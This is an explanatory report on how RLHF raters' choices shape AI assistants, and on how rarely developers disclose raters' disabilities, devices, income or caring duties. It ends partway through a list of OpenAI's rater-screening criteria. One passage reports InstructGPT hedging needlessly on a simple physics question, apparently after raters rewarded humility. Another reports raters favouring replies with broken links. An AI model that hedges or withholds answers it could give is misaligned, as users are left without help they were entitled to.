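# Whose Abilities and Circumstances Shape AI Preference Data

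## How do raters' choices become a model's idea of a helpful answer?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it. When OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Developers therefore train these models further, partly by using people's comparisons of answers.

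A rater, also called an annotator or labeler, is a person who compares or scores AI answers for training or evaluation. Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. The rater pool is everyone whose judgements go into one dataset. Many raters are paid contractors, while others are ordinary users who pick one of two replies in a chat window.

The classic way to train on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest public accounts, describing how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies have since become less open. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference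 data and the methods used to produce it.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to download a bank statement, and the model writes two candidate answers. Answer A tells the user to log in and click the green button. Answer B tells the user to log in, open "Statements" and choose the button labelled "Download PDF". A sighted rater picks A because it is shorter and easy to picture. A blind user would be better off with B, because screen readers (software that reads a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display) normally announce a button's label but not its colour.

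The dataset records the choice as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It does not record the rater's reason or how well the user can see. Both are hidden context, which means anything that affects which answer is better but is missing from the preference data.

OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and the training set for this stage held about 33,000 prompts. Some developers also ask how strongly a rater prefers one answer, but this information tends to get lost. For an early Anthropic assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected preference strengths, discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so rejecting an answer as unusable counted the same as rejecting it for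 being a bit wordy.

A second model then learns to predict the choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Each answer has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as exp(r), where r is the answer's score, dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the formula 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

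Solving the formula for the gap between the two scores gives r(A) - r(B) = ln(P/(1 - P)). If raters prefer A 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 90% it is about 2.2. Training chooses scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of -ln P(chosen beats rejected). With a 70–30 split, that average is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, whether the 30% chose B on a whim or because they could not use A.

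A developer rarely sees a 70–30 split on any one pair. OpenAI, for example, collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons to save money. The reward model estimates the likely split from similar pairs, which turns individual choices into general tendencies about length, wording and layout. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says the reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

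In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Bai and colleagues checked it against real choices and found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted those choices very well. They concluded that, within the range of scores tested, users should prefer higher-scoring answers at a predictable rate if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". This condition matters because a reward model that accurately predicts its raters' choices can still be wrong about a user who differs from them.

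In the last stage, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at this stage. The algorithm also penalizes the assistant for straying too far from the starting model, which keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately.

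Training on raters' choices can have a large effect. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained assistant has a helpfulness norm, which is the pattern of length, format, tone and assumed user that it treats as a good answer.

Raters' choices can give a model habits that nobody intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions to raters caused this hedging. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty, so raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favour them too. They did not test this explanation, but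 it shows how a mild tendency among raters could become a trait of the assistant.

A related problem is that raters mostly read answers without trying them. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Similarly, the sighted rater in the bank example never has to find the button.

### What newer methods change

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant straight from the recorded pairs, still using the Bradley-Terry formula (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that an AI judge, a language model that replaces the human rater, makes the comparisons for under a cent per prompt, while a person costs one to ten dollars or more. A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a written list of criteria, and the reward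 combines the scores on each (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

*RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest rubric reward, the fraction of criteria that an AI checker marks as passed. Rubrics began as guides for AI judges and have since become training rewards too, according to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026). Their advantage is that they make the standard visible. Anyone can read the criteria and see that none mentions colour, but a person or model still has to think of adding one that does.

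AI feedback has become the default in much of the field, but it hasn't made human raters obsolete. Lambert reports that the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgements went into those companies' latest models.

### Rating for training and rating for evaluation

Developers also use raters to evaluate finished models. The task often looks the same as in training, with raters choosing between two answers. In evaluation, though, their choices shape what the developer believes about the model rather than what the model learns, and so affect whether anyone notices its faults.

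OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these were what the company really cared about. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters who produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

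This is decent evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of about 40 contractors, but much weaker evidence about everyone else, because the held-out group came from the same two suppliers. The overlap was even closer at Anthropic, which used crowdworkers' choices between models to measure progress and also put those same comparisons into the training data. If neither the training raters nor the test raters include anyone who uses a screen reader, both groups can prefer the green-button answer.

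### Rating a stranger's conversation or one's own

OpenAI's raters mostly judged answers to other people's questions. Customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the rest. Raters had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater could read a prompt differently from how the user meant it, and that raters could not see where an answer would be used. This is context-blind rating, which means judging an answer without knowing the user's circumstances.

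OpenAI at first had raters mark whether an output was potentially harmful. It dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text contained violent content. Raters can more easily account for a need that the user states. They also recorded whether an output satisfied any constraint in the instruction, so a user who typed "I use a screen reader" would have given them information to use in judging the output.

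Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages, saw two replies to each, chose one and continued the conversation from there. Bai and colleagues mostly let them interpret "helpful" as they saw fit. A blind rater working this way could immediately reject the green-button reply. But the method captures only the raters' own situations, and even they may not have needed the answers, since coming up with requests was part of their job. A user who picks between two replies in ChatGPT is more likely to need the answer. Lambert notes that it remains an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because people may reward replies that flatter them or agree with them.

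Raters' own circumstances can also affect how they judge answers to a stranger. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations gave raters a question to use in borderline cases: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task? To answer it, raters imagine themselves as the user, but with their own eyesight, phone and finances. The question came after a long list of criteria and served only as a tie-breaker, so it probably decided a minority of judgements.

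Those criteria did ask raters to think about people from other countries. "Football", for instance, should not automatically mean the American game. The version printed in the paper has no similar line about disability or devices. It tells raters to mark down answers that ramble or assume context the user never gave. Both rules are sensible, but a strict rater might use them to mark down an answer that adds a sentence for people who cannot see the button.

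Other instructions have made the rater's own needs the main test. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), which draws partly on OpenAI's guidelines, defines a helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The sighted rater who picks the green button is following those instructions correctly.

### What a rater brings to the choice

Ouyang and colleagues warned that some ratings involve value judgements, which may depend on a contractor's identity, beliefs, cultural background and personal history. Most research on whose preferences models reflect has likewise focused on opinions and values, such as whether a model's answers lean left or right and whose morals underlie them.

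Raters also bring their abilities (how they see, hear, read, remember and move), their devices, and their life circumstances, such as money, free time, housing and people to look after. This report focuses on these factors, which have had far less attention. Any of these can produce a user constraint, which is a fact about a user's abilities, device, money, time or surroundings that limits which answers that user can take in or act on.

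Constraints should be considered separately from values because people who share the same values can face different constraints. A sighted rater might share a blind user's politics, religion and taste in prose, and still choose an answer that directs the user to "the green button." An opinion survey of the rater pool would not reveal this problem, and balancing the pool by political party would not fix it.

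The line between abilities or devices and life circumstances is less clear. An old phone with a cracked screen is a device, but it is usually also a matter of money. Circumstances can be even harder to capture in a comparison, because both candidate answers may fail in the same way. A customer with no internet access at home might understand A and B perfectly and have no use for either, when the useful advice was that a branch could print the statement. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in preference data is only better than the alternatives shown. Even a rater with no internet at home could not have recorded a preference for the printed copy, because only A and B were on the screen.

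## What have developers disclosed about their raters?

Most of what developers have published about their raters comes from a few optional surveys by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reported between 2020 and 2022. The results cover age, gender, ethnicity and education, and some also cover disability. None of the five sets of figures in the table below includes raters' income, the devices they work on, or whether they look after children or relatives. A developer may have asked about any missing item and kept the results private.

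### OpenAI's early surveys

In 2020 OpenAI trained a model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI found raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two data-labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Twenty-one raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, which OpenAI told them would not affect hiring or firing. Of these, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, about 85% had a degree, and nobody was 60 or older.

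Stiennon and colleagues also explained why they published these figures. They argued that if developers extend human feedback to tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include members of the groups the model will affect. Their table covers gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability or income, so readers can't use it to check whether the pool included blind people or people on low incomes.

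The survey also left out the researchers, although OpenAI defined a good summary as one they would consider good. OpenAI hired raters because the researchers could not do all the comparisons themselves, and it trained the raters to agree with the researchers. On a sample of tasks, the raters did so 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A constraint that no researcher had in mind could easily have been missing from the raters' training too.

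Two years later, 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered a similar survey. Ouyang and colleagues published the results as percentages, in which each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and none was 65 or older. Seventeen (89%) had an undergraduate or master's degree, and the other two had finished high school. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Their table uses the same five categories as the summarisation project's.

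More than half of the contractors did not answer, so "none aged 65 or older" describes only the respondents. If exactly one of the 40 contractors was 65 or older, and chance alone decided who answered, the survey had a 21 in 40 chance of missing that person. With four such contractors, the chance of missing all of them would be (21/40) × (20/39) × (19/38) × (18/37), or about 6.5%. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that older people were a small minority, but it can't show that there were none.

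Chance may not be the only explanation, because busy people skip optional surveys and some people avoid questions about their health even when a survey is anonymous.

### Why the number of raters can mislead

Some raters do far more work than others. For WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that looked up answers on the web, 56 contractors supplied the training data, and five of them supplied about half of it.

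One way to measure this concentration is to square each person's share of the data, add up the squares, and divide one by the total. If the five busiest contractors supplied 10% each and the other 51 split the rest evenly, the result is about 18, meaning the data would be as concentrated as if 18 people had each done the same amount of work. Any unevenness within either group would lower the figure.

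Anthropic's raters also contributed unevenly. For the assistant described in the previous section, Bai and colleagues sent regular high-priority work to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of this group's comparisons in a typical week. They tended to take on more work, and because Anthropic paid them by the task, they had a reason to finish conversations quickly.

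A demographic table counts each rater once, whether they made fifty comparisons or five thousand. A screen reader user could have influenced WebGPT far more as one of its five busiest raters than as one of the other 51. Developers could weight demographics by how much data each rater supplied, or limit how much any one person contributes. OpenAI set such a limit on the prompts for InstructGPT, accepting at most 200 from each customer.

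### Surveys that included disability

Anthropic published disability figures for its red team, a group of people who try to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 US crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness.

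Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a demographic survey that drew on US census categories. Four reported difficulty with mobility, one with vision, one with cognition, one with self-care, and two with something else. Nobody reported difficulty hearing, and 106 reported no disability.

The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link these answers to anyone's work. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks. The person with a vision difficulty may have been one of them or completed only a single task.

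Google also asked about disability when it built LaMDA, a chatbot. *LaMDA* (2022) has figures for 116 US crowdworkers who judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Of these, 15% were in a combined category for cognitive, hearing, medical, mental health, motor and vision conditions, 2% were in a separate vision category, and 7% preferred not to say. Combining the conditions makes the 15% figure much less useful here, because a deaf rater may read a written answer as easily as anyone else, while a blind rater may need it arranged differently.

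Google published a second table for the people who held the test conversations, a mix of employees, volunteers and crowdworkers. Of these people, 12% reported a disability, 91% had a college degree and none were 65 or older. Neither table covers the crowdworkers who judged whether LaMDA's replies made sense and were specific and interesting, a task closer to judging helpfulness.

A later red-teaming project, *STAR* (2024), found much higher rates. Among its US red teamers and annotators, 12.5% reported a vision disability, 2.9% a hearing disability, and only 45.7% said they had no disability. The project may have reached a different group of people, and the wording may also have mattered, since someone who wears glasses could reasonably tick "vision". None of these surveys shows how many raters used a screen reader, which is the figure that matters for the green-button answer.

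All these disability figures come from work on harmful output. They help show whether disabled people had a say in what counts as harmful, but an inoffensive reply can still be impossible for someone to use.

| Rater pool | Age | Education | Income | Disability | Device | Caring duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: 21 respondents, Stiennon and colleagues | None 60 or over | About 85% with a degree | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
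| InstructGPT: 19 respondents, Ouyang and colleagues | None 65 or over | 89% with a degree | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic red team: 115 respondents, Ganguli and colleagues | 2 people 65 or over | 64% with a degree | Not published | 9 people, 1 with a vision difficulty | Not published | Not published |
| Safety raters: 116 people, *LaMDA* | 4% 65 or over | 77% with a degree | Not published | 15% in a combined category, 2% vision | Not published | Not published |
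| Red teamers and annotators, *STAR* | Published | Not published | Not published | 12.5% vision, 2.9% hearing | Not published | Not published |

Education is a poor substitute for the information missing from the table. A contractor with a master's degree might earn a low wage, share an old laptop with a sibling, or rate answers while a baby sleeps. Any of these could affect how that person feels about a long reply.

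### A larger sample from PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants, 104 of whom completed only the survey. It links each participant's survey answers to any feedback they gave, so researchers can look for differences between groups.

PRISM included 106 people aged 65 or older, who made up 7.1% of participants. Half of all participants were under 35, and almost two-thirds were White. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people, describes both samples as leaning towards younger, highly educated and White participants.

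The follow-up group was noticeably older than the original pool, although the overall demographics stayed broadly similar. About 29% of the original participants under 35 took part again, compared with 46% of those aged 55 or older. One possible reason is that older participants had more spare time, but the age figures aren't enough to confirm this.

A larger pool is more likely to include people with uncommon constraints. Suppose 1% of a population has a particular constraint and a developer picks raters from that population at random. A pool of 40 would have a 67% chance of including nobody with the constraint (0.99^40), while a pool of 1,500 would include about 15 such people on average. Researchers would still have to ask about the constraint to find those 15, and they would have little data for studying them.

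### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined how disclosure has changed in the public documents for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents run up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). Only the early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with high-quality information, and all three developers later disclosed less or stopped disclosing.

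OpenAI gave no further information on raters' selection or background after InstructGPT. Anthropic's 2022 paper included more detail. According to Chalkidis, the paper's raters all worked in the US, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mainly disclosed what kinds of tasks its workers did and that it used several data work platforms to find and manage them.

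Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish the number of raters or their demographics. It described tests of reading, writing and how well people understood its guidelines, but these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Google wrote that it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects for Gemini, but did not say whether these included preference data. Chalkidis found nothing on how the developers of Gemma and Qwen chose their raters.

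The audit's description of the early raters as predominantly based in the US is true of Anthropic's raters, but only 17% of the InstructGPT respondents were American. The audit also treats OpenAI's figure of 53% Southeast Asian as the share living in that region, when the survey question was about ethnicity. OpenAI's table gives nationality but not country of residence, which would better indicate a rater's wages, prices and internet connection.

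Chalkidis considers secrecy a possible reason for the decline but gives more weight to other explanations: developers now focus on reasoning and tool-using models, may have had little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on AI-generated data. The reliance on AI-generated data matters most here, because if AI judges make most of the comparisons, a survey of human raters describes a smaller part of the training data.

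For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to its constitution, the written principles it used to guide AI feedback. Chalkidis thinks this most likely came from a project that surveyed roughly 1,000 US adults on how AI should behave. Participants wanted AI to understand disabled people and be adaptable for them. If so, public input can lead a developer to consider disability, but a general principle about rights may not stop a model from giving a blind user instructions that rely on seeing color, such as "click the green button."

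The early surveys still matter, partly because developers reuse one another's data. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons, which Meta combined with OpenAI's summarisation and WebGPT data, among other sources, to train Llama 2's reward models. Raters that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen therefore influenced Meta's model, and Meta could not ask them about their circumstances.

### Professionals as raters

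Developers now also use raters with professional credentials. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI supply doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists, who compare answers or write the rubrics described in the previous section. Subject experts had earlier tested the image generator DALL·E 2, and Ganguli and colleagues contrasted them with their own crowdworkers, whose expertise they did not know.

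Difficult tasks can push a rater pool toward more educated people even without a formal requirement. WebGPT's raters had to check whether sources supported the claims in an answer, and each comparison took about ten minutes. Most of the raters had at least an undergraduate degree.

Requiring a professional licence goes further by shutting out nearly everyone without a degree and most people under 25, and it probably raises the typical income of the pool. It could also bring in more people in their fifties and sixties than crowdwork does. Its effect on how many raters are disabled or have caring duties is harder to predict. Well-paid work from home may suit people who can't commute or keep regular hours, but they would first have had to complete years of professional training.

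Professionals can also know a lot about constraints they do not have themselves. An occupational therapist writing a rubric for cooking advice might ask whether someone could follow the recipe with one hand, because clients often need to. A chef might never think to ask. A developer that picks experts only for their knowledge of the subject could therefore miss this kind of experience.

Rubrics also give each expert more influence. An expert who leaves a criterion out of a rubric affects every answer the developer scores with that rubric, while a rater who overlooks a problem in a comparison affects one pair of answers.

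### Users as raters

Developers also collect comparisons from users of their own apps. Public arenas collect them from website visitors, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that the people giving OpenAI feedback have become far more diverse since InstructGPT, because users in 193 countries could take part as of January 2024. This is good evidence that more people can give feedback, but it doesn't show who does. Users in a hurry can ignore a request for feedback, and those who found the app unusable have probably stopped opening it. Arena visitors must know the site exists and have time to read two answers, so an unusually large share of them are probably AI enthusiasts.

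Users are still more likely than hired raters to need the answer, and they read it on their own devices. Someone with a small, cracked phone screen may choose the shorter of two replies because the longer one takes too much scrolling. That constraint is real, but unless the developer records the type of device, the choice looks like a general preference for short answers.

Developers have used this kind of anonymous judgement for years. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using community members' votes as a sign of quality. An upvote does not record the voter's age, eyesight or income.

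Companies could record one missing detail, the user's device, without a survey, because an app can usually detect whether it is running on a phone or a laptop. Storing this with each choice would let developers check whether phone users prefer different answers. An app can't detect income or caring duties in the same way, so developers would have to ask, and many users would reasonably want to know why.

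## Who does rating work, and who is kept out of it?

Labour researchers have asked workers about many things developers left out, including health, income and caring duties. Most of this research covers wider groups than RLHF raters. Data workers label, write and check all kinds of material for AI systems. Crowdworkers do small online tasks for anyone who posts them, and many of those tasks are academic surveys. The groups overlap. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the main platform studied in research on accessible crowdwork, also made most of the comparisons from Anthropic's core group of raters in 2022.

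### Disability among crowdworkers

*Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports an October 2020 survey of Mechanical Turk workers living in the US who did general crowdwork. Of the 1,097 who gave usable responses, 181 (16.5%) said they had a disability. An earlier estimate for the site was about 22%, and the figure for all US adults was about 26%.

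By these numbers, disabled people seem to do crowdwork, but less often than their share of the population would predict. That comparison is uncertain because estimates of their share vary widely. CEPR, a US think tank, notes that government surveys put the share of disabled adults anywhere from under 10% to over 40%, depending on the questions and how researchers interpret the answers. The Mechanical Turk respondents were also 37 on average, and disability becomes more common with age, so a group this young would probably have a lower disability rate than adults overall even if nothing kept disabled people out.

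The types of disability are more useful here than the total:

| Condition | Workers | Share of all 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, bad nerves or anxiety | 83 | 7.6% |
| Back or neck problems | 76 | 6.9% |
| Mental illness, phobias or other nervous disorders | 73 | 6.7% |
| Arm or hand problems | 58 | 5.3% |
| Leg or foot problems | 57 | 5.2% |
| Learning difficulties | 51 | 4.6% |
| Chest or breathing problems | 37 | 3.4% |
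| Difficulty hearing | 28 | 2.6% |
| Difficulty seeing, even with glasses or contact lenses | 25 | 2.3% |

Many workers appear in several rows. Another nine had some other condition, and 17 preferred not to name theirs.

If 40 raters were picked at random from these respondents, there would be about a 4% chance that none had depression or anxiety and about a 40% chance that none had difficulty seeing. The chance that none used a screen reader would be higher still, because many people with poor sight enlarge the text instead.

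The survey could also reach only people who were still using Mechanical Turk. Rechkemmer and Yin checked their forms against web accessibility guidelines and heard of no problems, but a blind person who had already given up on the site would never have seen the forms.

### Pay and living conditions

In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Some of the workers trained or rated chatbots, including through RLHF, while others judged search results or moderated content.

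AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. At some point, 22% had been homeless because they could not afford housing, and 34% reported a disability.

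The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints had more reason to answer, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry. They do show that people in serious difficulty work on AI systems. One interviewee, who had a master's degree and 15 years in fundraising, was training AI while living with her parents after neck injuries. Another worked from her home in Pennsylvania, checking content for safety while her daughter played or napped, because she could not afford childcare.

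Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) gives a more positive account of US data work. In its survey, 84% of annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce, and 91% said flexibility had drawn them to the job. The report is hosted on the website of Scale AI, which supplies raters and so has an interest in how the industry looks.

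The two surveys probably reached different workers, but they conflict less than they appear to. Some annotators in the Oxford Economics survey used their earnings to pay off debt or cover rising living costs. One in ten also looked after a family or household full-time.

Research outside the US has similar findings, although much of it concerns data work other than RLHF. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 data annotators in Latin America and describes women who juggled unpaid care and unpredictable platform work while worrying about money. They also had less access to the more skilled tasks. The survey is too small to measure how common this is. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite earlier research in Kenya, India, Venezuela and the Philippines, where outsourced data workers often worked for low wages and in traumatising conditions.

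In the 2020 survey, 68% of disabled respondents on Mechanical Turk treated their earnings from the site as their full-time income. About 78% earned between $10 and $200 a week there, so at least 46% were treating weekly earnings in that range as a full-time income.

Many of the people who produce AI training data know what it is like to be short of money, in pain or interrupted by a child. The people most likely to be missing are those who can't use the task interface at all.

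### Tasks that fail with a screen reader or keyboard

Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, ran an automatic checker on 100 survey tasks from Mechanical Turk. Only two passed the most basic level of the international web accessibility guidelines.

The most common faults involved labels. A sighted worker can see that the word "Gender" applies to the two round buttons beside it, but a screen reader can convey this only if the page's code links the word to the buttons. Of the 100 surveys, 93 had errors of this kind. In a rating task, the same fault could leave a blind rater with two buttons and no way to tell which one means "Answer A is better".

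Over half of the surveys had forms without a submit button, so pressing Enter did not send the answers. This is a problem for people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse, including many blind people and people with limited hand movement. In Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up survey, one worker whose hands did not work well relied mostly on voice recognition. He wanted surveys to give every link a label he could say aloud and to stop using sliders.

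Swaminathan and colleagues also examined 12 transcription tasks by hand and found that five required a mouse. One audio task put all its instructions inside an image, with no text version for a screen reader, so a blind worker who could have transcribed the recording had no way to read the instructions.

The check covered general crowdwork tasks and is now nine years old. An automatic checker flags possible barriers, which some workers may have found a way around.

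The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) includes screenshots of a real RLHF tool. One screen has a seven-point quality scale and a column of yes-or-no questions. On another, raters sorted several outputs into columns running from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". A blind person could use such a tool if its designers had labelled everything and provided a way to move outputs by keyboard. Comparing outputs would still take longer, because a screen reader user has to remember an earlier answer or listen to it again, while a sighted rater can glance back at it.

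### Phones, English and degrees

A five-column screen also suits a desktop computer far better than a phone. People who only have a phone might not be able to do the work at all, and software that tracks workers' time or activity is another barrier if it runs only on a computer.

A desktop-only rating tool can keep the limits of small screens out of preference data without excluding anyone who owns a phone. A rater with both a phone and a computer would do the rating on the computer, where an answer with a wide table could look tidy even if it was unreadable on the phone.

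Language also narrows the pool. More than 96% of InstructGPT's dataset was in English, so its raters had to read English well. In countries where good English depends on good schooling, this requirement probably favours people from better-off families. It may also shut out some deaf people who grew up with a sign language and learned written English as a second language.

A degree requirement is easier to defend when the task needs specialist knowledge, but employers may also require degrees for tasks that don't. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that apart from one task, those experts did the same work as people without advanced degrees. If that was typical, the requirement kept people out without making much difference to the ratings.

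### Timed tasks

Many data workers are given an "average estimated time" for each task. In the 2025 survey, 69% of respondents had to meet these times, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on something as long as an essay.

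Disabled crowdworkers report similar trouble. In Rechkemmer and Yin's first survey, 40% of them had difficulty finishing tasks on time more often than "sometimes", and they had this problem more often on average than other workers. One man with a neuromuscular disease said he usually took twice as long as others because he could not click a mouse fast enough. *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* (Uzor, Jacques and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,000 workers on the site and found that time limits and the way tasks were presented often did not accommodate disabled workers' needs, which left some of them anxious.

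Slower raters also earn less per hour when the employer pays for a task's estimated time. At $15 an hour, a task estimated at five minutes pays $1.25, so a rater who needs ten minutes earns $7.50 an hour. A worker at a search-rating company described this kind of arrangement to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, saying that if a video took ten minutes to review and the estimate was five, the pay covered only five.

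More than 60% of respondents to the 2025 survey had at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the estimated time was too short. If slow readers mostly skip the longest answers, the data will lack their votes on the comparisons where length matters most to them. Neither survey tested this, but developers could check it by comparing which tasks different raters skip.

Longer time limits would be an easy remedy. Ten of the 31 disabled workers who answered Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up survey wanted more time or the ability to pause the timer. One suggested setting the limit to at least three times the survey's expected length, since the person who posted it loses nothing if the extra time goes unused.

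### Approval ratings, tests and interviews

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can reject the finished work without penalty. Rejections lower a worker's approval rating, and a low rating can block access to better-paid tasks. One woman with social anxiety and depression made a few mistakes during a bad spell, had her work rejected, and stopped using the site for a while.

Over time, this can drive away people whose health varies, even if they do good work on most days. Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork?*, interviewed 17 disabled crowdworkers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults. They found that badly designed tasks could shut disabled people out and damage the reputations of those who took part.

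Workers could explain their situation and ask for an adjustment, but many prefer not to. In Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up, 11 of the 19 people who discussed their work with others had never mentioned their condition. Some thought it was irrelevant, while others feared discrimination or wanted privacy. Of the 42 people who answered the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey's question about accommodations (changes an employer makes because of a disability), only three had one. Independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of that sample, lack the protection that US disability law gives employees.

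Rechkemmer and Yin suggest letting workers tell the platform about a condition, so that it can give them more time without informing the person who posted the task. That would help with timers, but not with interfaces that don't work with a screen reader.

Some barriers come before the first paid task. In the 2025 survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for time spent on qualification tests. Someone who must first find a babysitter, or who can work for only an hour before pain sets in, risks more by taking an unpaid test than someone with a free afternoon.

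AI-run interviews are a newer hurdle. A system might mark down a candidate who speaks slowly or does not look at the camera, even if that person would be good at judging written answers. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Working with the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which 32 AI experts urged caution about using AI to screen job candidates and called for human oversight. They worried that AI screening could worsen bias but were unsure whether AI would help or harm disabled workers overall. That research concerns employment in general, so the effect on rater pools is a guess.

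### Screening for agreement

A person can get past all these barriers and still lose the chance to contribute what they know from their own life. OpenAI's selection of RLHF raters for InstructGPT shows how this could happen.

Ouyang and colleagues describe four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked material that might provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its researchers.
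- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several outputs by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured their agreement with researchers.
- **Writing answers.** Candidates responded to delicate prompts, and researchers scored the results from 1 to 7.
- **Knowing different groups.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

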